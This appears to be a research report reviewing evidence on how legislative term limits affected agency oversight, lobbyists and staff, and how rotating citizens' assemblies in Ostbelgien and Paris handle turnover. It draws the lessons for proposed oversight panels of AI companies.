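Legislators can skip checking on agencies more easily than they can skip the budget, which they have to vote on by a fixed date. California's legislature can attach requests for information to the budget and order the state's auditors to investigate an agency. Cain and Kousser found that after term limits it made far fewer of these requests and ordered fewer audits, with a narrower scope. One senator who chaired a committee told them that agencies stalled because they "know that they can wait us out". This elected senator reported from experience the tactic that Landa and Pevnick expected officials to use against legislators chosen by lot.

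California's legislature could still investigate when it wanted to. After term limits took effect, it mounted a successful inquiry into Charles Quackenbush, the state's insurance commissioner. Cain and Kousser concluded that the inquiry had depended on the skills of particular legislators, some of which a less experienced legislature might lack.

As term limits took hold in Michigan, Marjorie Sarbaugh-Thompson and colleagues carried out more than 400 interviews with legislators in four rounds between 1998 and 2004, according to Wayne State University's *Twelve-year study by Wayne State faculty shows term limits for Michigan legislators* (2010). They found that legislators spent much less time monitoring agencies after the limits than before, and that many newcomers did not realise this was part of the job. Sarbaugh-Thompson blamed the short time members had to learn and the lack of veterans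 to teach them, and suggested longer limits as a remedy. The project continued, and *Implementing Term Limits*, by Sarbaugh-Thompson and Thompson, draws on 460 interviews over thirteen years.

Newcomers who lack the background can still look for help if they know what to ask, but they will not look if they don't know that asking is part of the job. The Michigan finding suggests that a panel may first need a plain list of duties.

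The Michigan research has the advantage of following one legislature through the change, but it has no comparison state without limits, so it cannot rule out other causes. Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Strengthening Michigan's Structure for Legislative Oversight* attributes weak oversight to the strict limits, which kept members from gaining the expertise to ask hard questions. But it also notes that Michigan, unlike other states, had no routine system requiring agency heads to report their successes and problems, which is another possible cause. Such a system would require agency heads to appear on schedule even if no member remembered to ask.

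### Butcher's interviews

Butcher's dissertation tests the link between legislators' inexperience and their dealings with agencies more directly. In 2019 Butcher interviewed 101 legislators in Missouri, Nebraska, Ohio and Oklahoma, in person and for about half an hour each. Together these states have the four main kinds of term limit, which either last for life or allow a return, and apply either to each chamber or to total service. Fifty-five of the legislators were in their first term. The legislators rated on a five-point scale how much time they spent monitoring state agencies, and how much they relied on agency workers and on the governor's office. The percentages below come from Butcher's counts and leave out people who did not answer.

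| Answer | Time spent monitoring agencies | Reliance on agency workers | Reliance on the governor's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 5% | 30% |
| Little | 51% | 19% | 32% |
| Some | 27% | 48% | 31% |
| A lot | 9% | 27% | 7% |
| Most | 2% | 1% | 0% |

While 62% of members spent little or no time monitoring agencies, 76% relied on agency workers for at least some information, and agencies were a much more common source than the governor's office. When asked whether they went to agencies for information, one Oklahoma member replied, "how else will you know?" Several members distrusted what agencies told them. A Missouri representative complained that agencies stonewalled and that "because of term limits they wait us out", almost the same words the California senator had used nearly two decades earlier.

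An Ohio legislator who had served both before and after term limits thought that the executive had gained power but that its work had also become harder, because departments now had to explain themselves to each new group of legislators and teach them what they needed to know.

These percentages have no benchmark, since Butcher interviewed nobody in a state without term limits. Monitoring rarely wins votes, so legislators everywhere have little to gain from it, and some of those Butcher interviewed said the job belonged to the budget committees. Butcher therefore estimated the effect of limits by comparing legislators with different amounts of experience. The reasoning is that if newcomers behave differently from veterans, a law that produces more newcomers should change how the whole legislature behaves.

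The analysis merged the five answers into three levels and used ordered logistic regression to estimate how the odds of giving a higher answer change with each additional year served, after allowing for other factors. For reliance on agencies, the coefficient on experience was −0.048, with a standard error of 0.023. The odds of reporting heavier reliance therefore fell by about 5% with each year served, and by about 32% over eight years. If 28% of new members relied on agencies a lot or more, the estimate implies that about 21% of members with eight years' service would. The effect is not large, and it is only just statistically significant.

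For monitoring, the coefficient was 0.071, with a standard error of 0.056. Butcher reads this as showing that monitoring does not depend on experience, and concludes that limits have made legislatures more dependent on agencies but no less watchful. The estimate is too imprecise for so firm a conclusion, because it is based on only 82 legislators. Taken at face value, it means that the odds of reporting more monitoring rise by about 7% a year, a stronger effect than the one on reliance. But over eight years, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about a quarter in the odds to a fourfold rise. These interviews therefore can't establish whether experienced members monitor more, and the Michigan interviews, which found a decline over time, remain the better evidence on that point.

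Butcher's results also give a rough idea of how long independence takes. The dissertation predicts that members go from relying on agencies a lot to relying on them only a little after six to eight years of service, about when many of them have to leave. That is much longer than the six-month learning period used as an illustration earlier. But legislators deal with every subject a state government handles, and the prediction is no more precise than the coefficient it is based on.

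### Writing stricter laws before leaving

Vakilifathi argues that legislators under term limits control agencies by writing more detailed laws. They know they will not be around to check what an agency does with a law, so they write it to leave the agency less choice. Detailed laws also give them an achievement to show voters when they run for another office. On this account, the decline in monitoring is partly a shift to controlling agencies through the laws themselves.

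Vakilifathi tested the idea on state laws that set out how authorities such as local school boards may open, renew or close charter schools, which are publicly funded schools with more freedom than ordinary ones. The study used a computer program to separate phrases that require an action from phrases that allow it in more than 6,500 sentences from 42 states between 1991 and 2013. After a state adopted term limits, its legislature added 21% more mandatory words to these laws. Each 1% rise in the share of legislators serving their final term went with 0.94% more. *Constraining Bureaucrats Today Knowing You'll Be Gone Tomorrow*, Vakilifathi's journal article, presents the result as control exercised in advance instead of checks made afterwards.

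This is the best evidence that people with short terms can protect themselves against people who stay, because it measures what legislatures wrote and, for 12 states, compares laws before and after term limits. A panel could do something equivalent by writing a list of what a company must disclose and when, which would still bind the company after the members who wrote it had left.

This finding may not apply to other laws, because charter schools are only one subject and were new in the 1990s, when legislatures were writing these laws for the first time. Counting mandatory words also does not show who chose them. Cain and Kousser found that California's laws became broader and more complex after limits, and Niemi and Rulison suggest that members may have been relying more on staff to draft them. A stricter law could therefore reflect the wishes of a lobbyist or an official as easily as those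 of a new member. A strict rule also does little if nobody checks whether the agency follows it, and members in California and Michigan were doing less of that checking.

### Did the limits cause the change?

Most of these studies are hard to interpret because states chose whether to adopt limits. If voters turned to limits because their legislatures were already failing, weak oversight afterwards would not show that the limits caused it. Fowler (2024), reviewing research on term limits for the University of Chicago, describes this problem in his own work on economic growth. Growth was lower after states limited legislators' terms, but states tended to adopt limits when their economies were already declining, so he calls the evidence only suggestive.

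The ballot initiative reduces this worry somewhat, because whether a state adopted limits depended heavily on whether its citizens could put a law on the ballot, and that rule was usually much older than the troubles of the 1990s. But the initiative also complicates the comparison between states. Voters in initiative states have used ballot measures to cap taxes and fix spending, as Kousser told the legislators, which leaves a legislature with less of the budget to change. Illinois, one of Kousser's two comparison states, has had a single initiative in its history. Cain and Kousser tried to avoid the problem in California by choosing areas of spending where officials still had real discretion.

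Newer studies use stronger designs but address a slightly different question. Fouirnaies and Hall (2018) used records of about 780,000 bills and more than 16 million votes, covering roughly 6,000 legislators in states with term limits. They compared how each legislator's behaviour changed on becoming ineligible for re-election with the change over the same period among colleagues who could still run. Legislators who could no longer run sponsored fewer bills, did less on committees and missed more votes. The effect was largest among those who never sought office again. The design deals well with differences between states because it compares legislators with themselves.

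This result measures lost motivation rather than lost memory, though, since legislators in their final term are usually among the most experienced in the chamber and still do less. It is also hard to reconcile with Vakilifathi's finding that laws become stricter as more members reach their final term, unless departing members write fewer but stricter laws or leave the drafting to others. The loss of motivation matters less for a panel chosen by lot, whose members never face re-election.

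In his review, Fowler states flatly that term limits cause legislators to lose influence to staff, bureaucrats and governors. He cites a 1998 survey article and Kousser's 2005 book, both from the first years of the reform. His stronger causal evidence concerns other outcomes, such as effort and polarisation, so the claim most relevant to an oversight panel is based on older and weaker research designs than the rest of the review.

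Those early studies covered an unusual period, when veterans who had served for decades all left within a few years. Butcher argues that researchers mistook this disruption for a lasting effect, and that legislatures have since adjusted, in some cases by creating new offices to gather information for members. California in 2012 and Michigan in 2022 also replaced separate caps for each chamber with a single cap of 12 years, which lets a member stay in one chamber and learn its work. Cain and Kousser had recommended a similar change in 2004, with a cap of 14 years.

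But the early disruption recurred, because legislators who arrive together reach their term limits together. Vakilifathi reported that Michigan was due to lose 70% of its senators this way in 2019, nearly two decades after the limits first reached that chamber.

Fowler also lists how much officials improve with experience as an unsettled question. Experience is hard to study because everyone serving in a legislature gains it at the same rate while other things change around them. In the closest evidence he cites, James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose studied governors in states that had moved from a one-term to a two-term limit. They compared governors who were barred from running again in their first term with governors barred in their second. The second-term governors produced higher economic growth and lower borrowing costs. Fowler credits this to voters, who had kept the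 better governors and removed the worse ones. Learning on the job would produce the same pattern, and of the two explanations, only learning would apply to an unelected panel.

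## Did term limits make lobbyists and legislative staff stronger?

Critics of term limits predicted that lobbyists and legislative staff would gain power as experienced members left. Lobbyists, like agency officials, stayed in state capitals while legislators came and went, and so did at least some staff. Lobbyists resemble the company employee who briefs an oversight panel more closely than agency officials do, because lobbyists and company employees both have an interest in the outcome and hold information that the people deciding need.

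### What lobbyists reported

Gary Moncrief and Joel Thompson asked lobbyists in five states with term limits about the limits' effects. *On the Outside Looking In* (2001) reports that the lobbyists largely agreed that influence had moved away from the legislature and towards the governor, administrative agencies and interest groups. Their accounts of changes inside the legislature varied by state, partly depending on how professional the legislature was, meaning how long it sat, how much it paid members and how much it spent on staff. Moncrief and Thompson's *Lobbyists' Views on Term Limits* (2001) adds that lobbyists thought limits had changed the nature of their own job.

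Lobbyists are well placed to judge where influence lies, because their work depends on knowing whom to persuade. But they were describing their own trade, and they have reason to tell clients that interest groups matter more than they used to. All five states had term limits, so the survey can't show whether legislatures without limits were also losing power. The survey also came early. Before the 2000 elections, only California and Maine had replaced nearly all the members of a chamber because of limits, so many of the lobbyists were probably describing the first wave of departures.

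The differences between states make the survey more credible, because lobbyists who were just repeating a common complaint would probably have said the same things everywhere. The lobbyists' agreement about interest groups is harder to interpret, because a lobbyist may think that interest groups as a whole have gained without thinking that their own clients have.

### Newcomers who need lobbyists but distrust them

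Christopher Mooney, who studied lobbying for a 2007 book on term limits, found that the limits both helped and hurt lobbyists. In Niemi and Rulison's summary of his work, legislators who have no time to become experts on a subject rely more on experienced lobbyists for information. But limits also break up lobbyists' relationships with veteran members, which had given some interests disproportionate influence. Lobbyists must work harder to make their case because many legislators are in their first term, and new members tend to be more suspicious of them. Veteran lobbyists complained of having to keep educating newcomers.

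Suspicion protects new legislators only if they have another source of information. Those who distrust the only available account of a bill can ignore it but can't correct it.

In *K Street on main*, Strickland and Crosson (2022) tested whether clients value lobbyists more for their information or for their connections. They studied lobbyists who represent several clients at once, sometimes with conflicting interests. One earlier count found 220 who were registered for tobacco and health-care interests at the same time. Strickland and Crosson argue that clients hire such lobbyists mainly for the people they know, because access to a powerful legislator is useful to almost any client, whereas expertise in one subject is not. High turnover among legislators should bring these lobbyists more business if clients pay mainly for information, and less if they pay for access.

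Strickland and Crosson gathered states' lists of registered lobbyists and their clients from 1986 to 2013. For each state they calculated a density, the share of all possible pairs of clients that had a lobbyist in common. A state with g clients has g(g − 1)/2 possible pairs, so if E pairs share a lobbyist the density is

2E / (g(g − 1)).

Twenty clients, for example, make 190 pairs, and if three pairs share a lobbyist, the density is 3/190, or 0.016. A higher density means fewer lobbyists hold more of the contracts.

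The average state's density, the share of client pairs with a lobbyist in common, rose from 0.017 in 1989 to 0.032 in 2011. But when a state's turnover rose by about ten percentage points, its density fell by about 0.0046. In a state with 100 clients and a density of 0.05, that would reduce the number of pairs sharing a lobbyist from about 248 to 225. States with term limits had densities about 0.0053 lower than similar states without them, or about a third of the average state's rise between 1989 and 2011.

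This is good evidence that turnover hurts lobbyists who rely on their connections, because the main tests follow each state over time and the effect of term limits held up under three estimation methods. It doesn't show that lobbying as a whole became less effective. A company with its own experts may have lost nothing when well-connected lobbyists lost clients, and may even have gained because new legislators needed information. An AI company's policy team is more like those in-house experts than like a hired lobbyist with 40 clients.

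Shorter relationships may also have made lobbying rougher. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why clout of lobbyists is growing* gives no statistics, but reports that observers linked term limits to some ugly incidents in California. One lobbyist posted parts of legislators' Social Security numbers online after an internet-privacy bill failed, and another swore at two staff members and threatened political retribution. The newspaper called such behaviour uncommon. Galanter's account of repeat players would still lead one to expect it, since a lobbyist who will need a legislator's help for 20 years has more reason to be polite than one who will need it for six.

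### Where the campaign money went

Campaign contributions are a check on what lobbyists said, because interest groups tend to give money to the legislators they think have influence. *Term Limits, Campaign Contributions, and the Distribution of Power in State Legislatures* (Apollonio and La Raja, 2006) compared contributions to incumbents before and after limits took effect in Arizona, California, Florida and Maine. For comparison, it used two election cycles in Iowa, Massachusetts, Washington and Wisconsin, where no limits were in force. The table gives average contributions in 2002 dollars per 1,000 people in a legislator's district.

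| Recipient | States with limits: before | States with limits: after | States without limits: first cycle | States without limits: second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party leaders | $2,646 | $1,196 | $1,420 | $2,516 |
| Committee chairs | $1,138 | $660 | $794 | $899 |
| Other members | $839 | $693 | $724 | $790 |
| All incumbents | $983 | $690 | $763 | $891 |

Contributions fell by 30% in the states with limits and rose by 17% in the others. Leaders lost the most. They had received more than three times as much as an ordinary member before limits, but less than twice as much afterwards. After allowing for other influences, such as elections for governor and public funding of campaigns, Apollonio and La Raja estimated that limits reduced contributions in lower houses by $517 per 1,000 residents, or more than $200,000 for a member of California's Assembly. In upper houses, where many new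 members have experience from the lower house, the estimated fall was only $169 and could have been due to chance.

Apollonio and La Raja describe the change as a move from wholesale to retail. A group that used to give to a party leader who could deliver votes now had to approach members one at a time. An earlier study by Apollonio and two colleagues found that tobacco companies spent the same total before and after term limits but divided it among more legislators, which gave the companies wider access.

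Interest groups may have gained from the fall in contributions if they could get the same results from less experienced legislators for less money. Donors may also have given less because the legislature mattered less, which would fit what lobbyists told Moncrief and Thompson. Some of the money may have gone elsewhere, such as to candidates for the open seats that term limits create. Apollonio and La Raja counted only gifts to incumbents seeking re-election.

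Other figures on money conflict with Apollonio and La Raja's. In a study of California published by the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), Cain and Kousser reported that special-interest money still went to legislative leaders in roughly the same proportions and in ever-rising amounts. California may be an exception, because Apollonio and La Raja's results did not change when they left it out. In *Term limits and interest group influence*, England compared 24 states between 1998 and 2008, found more lobbyists and higher contributions in those with term limits, and concluded that interest groups had become more entrenched.

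England's figures begin in 1998, so they can't show whether the same states already had more lobbyists before voters adopted limits. Some of the largest states, including California and Florida, have limits, and large states would attract more lobbyists anyway. England's result is also compatible with Strickland and Crosson's. If clients who once shared a well-connected lobbyist began to hire their own, the number of lobbyists would rise while the density fell.

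### Copied bills and thin staffing

Legislators without much time or expertise can also copy the text of a law from somebody else. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray 2018) describes a Missouri bill that the governor vetoed because it referred to the wrong federal statute. Legislators had copied the mistake from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of businesses and conservative state legislators. Missouri has term limits, but similar mistakes happen in states without them, so the case is weak evidence that term limits help interest groups. Indiana has never had term limits, and its legislators borrowed provisions for a religious-freedom law that, once combined, gave businesses room to discriminate against gay and transgender people. They had to amend the law soon after passing it.

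To find out which legislatures copy most, Hansen and colleagues compared the texts of nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between states from 1982 to 2014. They used cosine similarity, a method for detecting plagiarism that turns each text into a list of word counts and measures how closely two lists match. The score is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Only states that adopt a policy have a text to compare, and those states may be unusual, so they first estimated how likely each state was to adopt the policy and then how much it copied.

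Less professional legislatures copied more from states that had acted earlier. The most likely reason was a shortage of money for staff, though Hansen and colleagues did not consider the evidence for this conclusive.

This result is about resources, not length of service. A legislature can have long sessions, good salaries, a large staff and strict term limits, as California does. Copying another state's law is different from copying an interest group's draft, although some of the 12 policies had model bills. A study linking copying to short service would have to compare one legislature's bills before and after term limits, with staffing unchanged.

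Short service and thin staffing need different remedies. The American Prospect attributes a legislature's capacity for independent judgment to specialisation, members who stay long enough to know the players and their interests, and staff who answer the legislature's own questions. California's Proposition 140 damaged both member experience and staffing. Kousser analysed data from all 50 states and records from six legislatures, and found that term limits reduced whatever professionalism had increased. If the two have opposite effects, money for staff should make up for some of what is lost through short terms.

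Strickland and Crosson's study comes closest to separating the effects of turnover and staff spending, because it includes both in the same calculation. Lobbying contracts were less concentrated in states with higher turnover, and rising staff spending was also associated with less concentration. Strickland and Crosson suggest that a larger staff gives interest groups more ways into a legislature, so they have less need to hire the few lobbyists who know its members. On this evidence, well-connected lobbyists would do worst in a legislature with short terms and plenty of staff.

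### The staff who taught the newcomers

Most legislatures responded to term limits by asking more of their staff. Niemi and Rulison report that legislators tended to hire more experienced employees, and that almost every legislature set up training for new members on subjects from writing bills to dealing with lobbyists.

*Shifting Power in Sacramento* (Robinson, 2011) examines how term limits affected the staff of California's legislature. Robinson interviewed 18 senior employees, 17 of whom had worked there since before 1996, when the limits began to take effect. Ten said they now did more teaching, and many described a shift from informing members to advising them. One had given Willie Brown, a long-serving Speaker of the Assembly, only analyses, but now almost always added a recommendation, which legislators usually followed. Another recalled a committee meeting in 1993, when veterans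 had already begun to leave. An Assembly member took him out of the room and demanded to know how to vote, saying, "We don't know enough anymore!" A budget consultant said that California sent staff to a national conference of legislatures in 2009, while the other states sent members.

These are the recollections of people who stayed and did well, and Robinson contacted the best-paid staff first. An online survey has a similar bias, because the interviewees were asked to pass it on to their own staff. About 71% of its 23 respondents rated their own expertise as high or very high, while 60% rated that of the legislators they advised as moderate or moderately low, but people in most professions would rate themselves at least as highly as their bosses.

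According to employment records, the share of California Senate staff with more than five years' service fell from 58% in 1990 to 41% in 2009. In the Assembly it rose slightly, but only to 35%. Budget cuts were part of the reason. Proposition 140 cut the legislature's operating budget by 40%, and the Legislative Analyst's Office, which gives nonpartisan budget advice, shrank from 98 people to 43 in two years.

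Term limits also made staff jobs less secure, because people who work for one legislator lose their employer when that legislator has to leave. A senior employee told Robinson that turnover in members' offices had risen from under 10% to between 30% and 35%, while some leadership and support offices still had low turnover. Staff who worked for an individual legislator therefore rotated almost as fast as the legislator did, and were much less of an insider group than staff who worked for an institution and could outlast the members. Some institutional staff told Robinson that they could wait out a difficult legislator, much as agencies did.

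Robinson compared California with Illinois, which has no limits. By 2009 about 39% of Illinois Senate staff had more than five years' service, close to California's 41%. But Robinson had no Illinois figures from 1990, so California's decline may have been part of a wider one, and the retirement of an older generation may also have contributed. Pay rose faster in California's Senate than in the Illinois House between 2006 and 2009, which Robinson takes as a sign that staff had become more valuable. This is weak evidence, because the comparison begins ten years after limits took effect and uses an upper house in one state and a lower house in the other.

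Robinson concludes that term limits made staff "potentially more powerful, but less competent". Members still had the votes, and some resented depending on staff and ignored them. Some of the lost experience also moved to private firms. In 2010 two former state senators and a Democratic strategist launched a firm to sell their knowledge of the capitol, and local journalists complained that the legislature was losing its institutional memory to such companies. This may not be typical, as other research by Strickland found that proportionally fewer legislators become lobbyists in states with higher turnover.

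### The Cato Institute's objection

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that supports term limits, reviewed the research when limits had affected just over 700 seats. It concluded that, contrary to what critics had predicted, term limits had not strengthened interest groups, state bureaucracies or legislative staffs.

Its claim about bureaucracies is the hardest to defend, because legislators and lobbyists both reported that agencies had gained power, despite having different interests. The decline in monitoring in California and Michigan also suggests that agencies gained power.

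Cato has a better case on interest groups, because long friendships with powerful members lost much of their value. In a separate commentary, Cato reported that California's campaign spending since 1992 was 44% lower under term limits. Limits forced nobody out of the Assembly until 1996, so some of that saving came while veteran members were still there. PPIC found that special-interest money to leaders kept rising, but total campaign spending could still have fallen. Neither figure measures how often interest groups got what they wanted.

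Basham (2003), a Cato fellow, argues that the campaign to repeal term limits came from people who felt threatened by them. If lobbyists and staff joined it, that would suggest they expected limits to weaken them. But they had other reasons to dislike limits, because lobbyists had to keep starting again with new members and staff had to keep looking for new jobs.

The overall effect on lobbyists is therefore unclear, because those who relied on friendships lost influence, those who relied on knowledge probably gained it, and no study measures the balance. Cato is right that staff as a whole did not clearly gain, at least in California, where many were fired or left. But the few who stayed had more say over policy than before, and one Assembly chief of staff warned Robinson that legislative leaders were not around long enough to remove them.

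## What happens in citizens' assemblies that replace members on a schedule?

Citizens' assemblies are more like the proposed AI panels than legislatures are, because their members are chosen by lottery and few are building a political career. Most assemblies meet for a single purpose and disband, but a few are permanent and keep bringing in new members. Kalaycı and Micha (2026) say in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* that replacements usually happen every six months or every year.

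### The citizens' council in Ostbelgien

The longest record comes from Ostbelgien, the German-speaking Community of Belgium. About 77,000 people live there, and their parliament makes its own laws on subjects such as health and education. In February 2019 it voted unanimously to create a Permanent Citizens' Dialogue. *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2020) describes the original rules. Niessen and Reuchamps were both in the expert group that proposed the design, and they acknowledge that politicians and experts created the scheme without asking the public.

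The Dialogue has two bodies. A Citizens' Council of 24 people chooses topics and checks what politicians do with the results. For each topic, a separate Citizens' Assembly of 25 to 50 residents aged 16 or over meets for several weekends, writes recommendations and disbands. The council draws its members by lot from people who have already sat in an assembly, so newcomers know something about the process. Under the original rules, council members served for 18 months, and a third left every six months.

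The first council had no former assembly members to draw on, so the six party groups in parliament each named one member, six more came from a trial panel held in 2017, and a lottery among residents filled the other 12 places. Of the 1,000 residents invited to enter the lottery, 115 agreed.

The council sets the agenda, which mini-publics seldom do, according to Owen and Smith. Residents, party groups, the government and council members can all suggest topics, but the council picks one and words the question. BRF, the region's German-language broadcaster, reports that five years after the original law, parliament gave its own presiding committee the right to propose topics, from which the council may choose. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), who have studied the Dialogue since its conception, report in *The Ostbelgien Model* that at least one topic must now come from that committee. They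 welcome the closer contact but warn that parliament's control over the agenda needs watching. In November 2026 the council invited all residents to propose and vote on topics for the 2027 assembly, according to BRF's *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027*.

The reform also tied council terms to the assemblies. Velghe and colleagues write that a third of the council leaves after each assembly. Since parliament now plans about one assembly a year, a full term would last about three years, twice as long as before.

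A permanent secretary does the administrative work for both bodies, manages the budget, attends council meetings as an adviser and reports on how politicians are carrying out the recommendations. The council supervises the secretary and can issue guidelines, but the parliament's secretary general appoints the secretary, who belongs to the parliament's staff. The council therefore relies on a parliamentary employee to find out whether the parliament is keeping its promises.

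### Who came, and what they learned

The researchers who observed the Dialogue counted the members present at each session. *Observation report on the second citizens' assembly of the permanent citizens' dialogue* (Niessen, Gebauer et al., 2022) covers an assembly on inclusive education, and *Beobachtungsbericht zur dritten Bürgerversammlung des Permanenten Bürgerdialogs in Ostbelgien* (Gebauer, Niessen et al., 2022) covers the next one, on housing.

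| Session | Inclusive education (2021) | Housing (2021–22) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 27 |
| Second | 22 | 26 |
| Third | 13 | 23 |
| Fourth | 14 | 17 |
| Fifth | No session | 21 |
| Sixth | No session | 18 |

The education assembly finished with 58% of its starting number, and the housing assembly with 67%. Most people who missed the later education sessions told the secretary they had Covid or were worried about catching it. For housing, the organisers had recruited 30 people because they expected losses, and more of those who missed a session came back. Even so, the working group on the role of local councils ran out of members, and the assembly made no specific recommendations on that subject.

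Assemblies don't always lose members at this rate. DemocracyNext's *End of Life Citizens’ Assembly Concludes with 92% Consensus* reports that 184 of the 185 members of a one-off French assembly on assisted dying took part from start to finish. That assembly dealt with a question of national importance, and the Ostbelgien sessions took place during the pandemic, so the difference is weak evidence about permanent bodies in general. Still, a panel that expects to lose a third of its members every six months will have less experience than planned if others also stop coming.

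By the third of their four weekends, members of the education assembly knew a good deal about many parts of the subject. If learning this took them two weekends, they had half their time left, as would a member who spent the first six months of a 12-month term learning. But at the end of the third weekend, some still could not say what the Service for Independent Living, the regional agency for people with disabilities, was or did. Others didn't know what would happen to their recommendations.

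*Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, a more critical account of the first two assemblies by Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, helps to explain these gaps. Nobody briefed members on the region's legal powers or existing policies, and the sessions included very little time on how the Dialogue worked. Politicians later said that nine of the 44 recommendations proposed things that already existed.

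The housing assembly avoided some of this. One of its working groups disbanded after finding that the region already had enough services for many of the problems it had identified, but that they were poorly publicised. The organisers had also adopted several of the researchers' earlier suggestions on recruitment and moderation. The Dialogue therefore improved even though each assembly had new members. The lessons must have passed through people who stayed from one assembly to the next, such as the secretary, some council members and the researchers.

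### Who steered the discussions

Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues attended all the meetings of the first two assemblies and saw members of both rely heavily on the moderator and the secretary. The pandemic had interrupted each assembly, and when members returned, the moderator summarised their progress and set the agenda for the remaining work, concentrating on points made by experts and generally disregarding those raised by members. A long break probably affects a group much as rotation does, because in either case members need someone to tell them where the discussion stands.

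The secretary shortlisted the experts, almost all of whom worked in Ostbelgien. Members did not ask for other experts. The very few members who brought in their own research drove the recommendations, so a newcomer could gain influence by preparing independently.

The same research group was kinder in its report on the education assembly, which it wrote at the secretary's request and addressed to the parliament. The group called the moderation very professional and found that nobody outside the assembly had influenced how members narrowed the topic. Members could ask to hear more people, and some wanted to. Others disagreed because time was short, and nobody had prepared for it. The two accounts don't contradict each other, but the researchers needed the secretary's consent to observe, which may have discouraged them from dwelling on her influence in a report to her employer.

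In the education assembly, some experts described only the successes of their own services. Niessen and colleagues noticed that members questioned these experts critically, sometimes because their accounts were so positive, and that a few members became almost harsh. New legislators were similarly suspicious of lobbyists. But assembly members still depended on the shortlist for anyone who might correct a one-sided account.

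The housing assembly's new moderator began with residents' experiences of housing and sent members' questions to the experts in advance. Members then chose whom to hear from a list the secretary had prepared. They heard a ministry official, the head of the local public housing company and two mayors, all of whom had some responsibility for housing in the region. Towards the end, members observed that they had paid less attention to the economic side of housing. A wider list might have prevented that, although members had also chosen to turn to social questions early on.

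The council relied on the secretary too, even though many of its members had already served in an assembly. The law required politicians to respond to recommendations but did not specify how the council should track those recommendations between formal meetings. Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues saw the secretary suggest tools, such as a tracker for recommendations, and explain how parliament worked. When follow-up on two assemblies overlapped, the council felt overwhelmed and decided to hold only one assembly a year. Serving in an assembly had not prepared members to monitor a government.

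The council may also have less power in practice than in law. Under the 2019 law, the council appoints the moderator and an advisory committee that compiles the documents for each assembly. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) describes the secretary as supplying the information, inviting the experts and selecting the moderator. That description may simplify work that the council and secretary share. If it is accurate, some of the choices that most affect what members hear have passed from the rotating council to the secretary, its permanent employee.

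### What happened to the recommendations after members left

Ostbelgien requires follow-up by law, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The responsible parliamentary committee must hold three public sessions with each assembly's members: one to hear the recommendations, one to respond to them, and one a year later to report on progress. Politicians who reject a recommendation must give reasons. Michigan's legislature had no comparable routine for state agencies.

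Short terms can still end before the process does. The housing assembly met from October 2021 to February 2022, and the committee responded that July, so the final session was due in July 2023. A council member who joined when the assembly opened would have left in April 2023, three months before that session. Someone who joined the council from the assembly in March 2022 would still have been there.

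Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues classified the politicians' final response to every recommendation from the first two assemblies.

| Response | Care assembly | Inclusive education assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in full | 2 | 6 |
| Accepted with minor changes | 3 | 4 |
| Accepted with major changes | 4 | 7 |
| Already exists | 4 | 5 |
| Refused | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 13 | 31 |

Politicians accepted only eight of the 44 recommendations as written and made major changes to 11 others, sometimes altering their purpose. The care assembly, for example, wanted to attract more nurses by offering several kinds of training and letting students move easily between them. The government feared this would lower standards and instead proposed making entry easier for people with lower-level care qualifications. The researchers attribute such changes partly to politicians checking whether the proposals were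 feasible only after the assembly had finished. They also say disruption and falling attendance may have weakened the proposals. Members of the education assembly who stayed to the end did not want to delete contributions from colleagues who had stopped coming.

Results look better in *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, which reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, 20 of them from the housing assembly. But the count includes recommendations that parliament had modified, and the article relies on the permanent secretary to assess the scheme. It does list concrete changes, such as scholarships for students in understaffed occupations, on condition that they later work in the region.

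Some proposals carried over after the members who made them had left. In 2022 an assembly called for a partial ban on smartphones in schools, a later group argued for a total ban, and the total ban took effect in 2025, according to Carnegie UK. The later group had entirely new members, but it could build on the earlier work because the first recommendation was public and specific.

The council also lost members who felt ignored. During the follow-up on care, some of them met an elected official to discuss training that combines work and study, and resigned after finding the official unprepared and unwilling to engage. At the final public session, politicians accused them of giving up, but then began inviting the council to committee meetings more often. Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues recorded no comparable dispute over the education assembly, even though politicians refused nearly a third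 of its recommendations. The resignations seem to have achieved more than patient follow-up had, and the members who stayed gained from them.

Velghe and colleagues report that council members now regularly meet ministers and sit in on committee sessions, which goes beyond the written updates the law requires. Former participants can also enter parliament. BRF identifies the Socialist member Mechtilde Neuens, who spoke in the debate on an assembly's migration proposals, as a former participant in the Dialogue.

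### Paris and Aachen

Paris created a permanent assembly in 2021. It has 100 members chosen by lot, and its first cohort sat from November 2021 to March 2023, according to Ville de Paris' *L’Assemblée citoyenne de Paris en 8 questions* (2024). FIDE, a European organisation that works on democratic innovation and took part in the project, says members serve for one year, which can be extended by six months, and receive €44 per half-day of work. Members of a cohort appear to leave together, unlike those of Ostbelgien's council.

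The Paris assembly has stronger formal powers. P2P Foundation's *Paris Citizens Assembly* lists the rights to submit a local bill to the elected city council, evaluate an existing policy, and question the council as its own members do. The council must answer every recommendation. In July 2024 it adopted a bill on homelessness that the assembly had drafted.

In *From Recommendations to Implementation*, DemocracyNext founder Chwalisz credits this result to the final stage of drafting, when assembly members worked directly with politicians and civil servants, and regards this as an innovation to copy. It addresses the problem seen in Ostbelgien, where politicians altered proposals after members had finished. But it also involves officials while members are still deciding what to ask for. A member with a year's experience may find it hard to tell whether a civil servant's objection concerns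 the law or the department's preferences. If the finished text matches the city's wishes, either side could have persuaded the other.

The third cohort addressed the rules of participation in its bill, Assemblée citoyenne de Paris' *De nouveaux pouvoirs pour décider des Parisiennes et Parisiens* (2025), which concerns new powers for Parisians to take decisions. Like the legislators who wrote stricter laws before their terms ran out, members could use a short term to leave rules behind them. They relied on the people in power to do so, because the city's executive presented the bill on the assembly's behalf.

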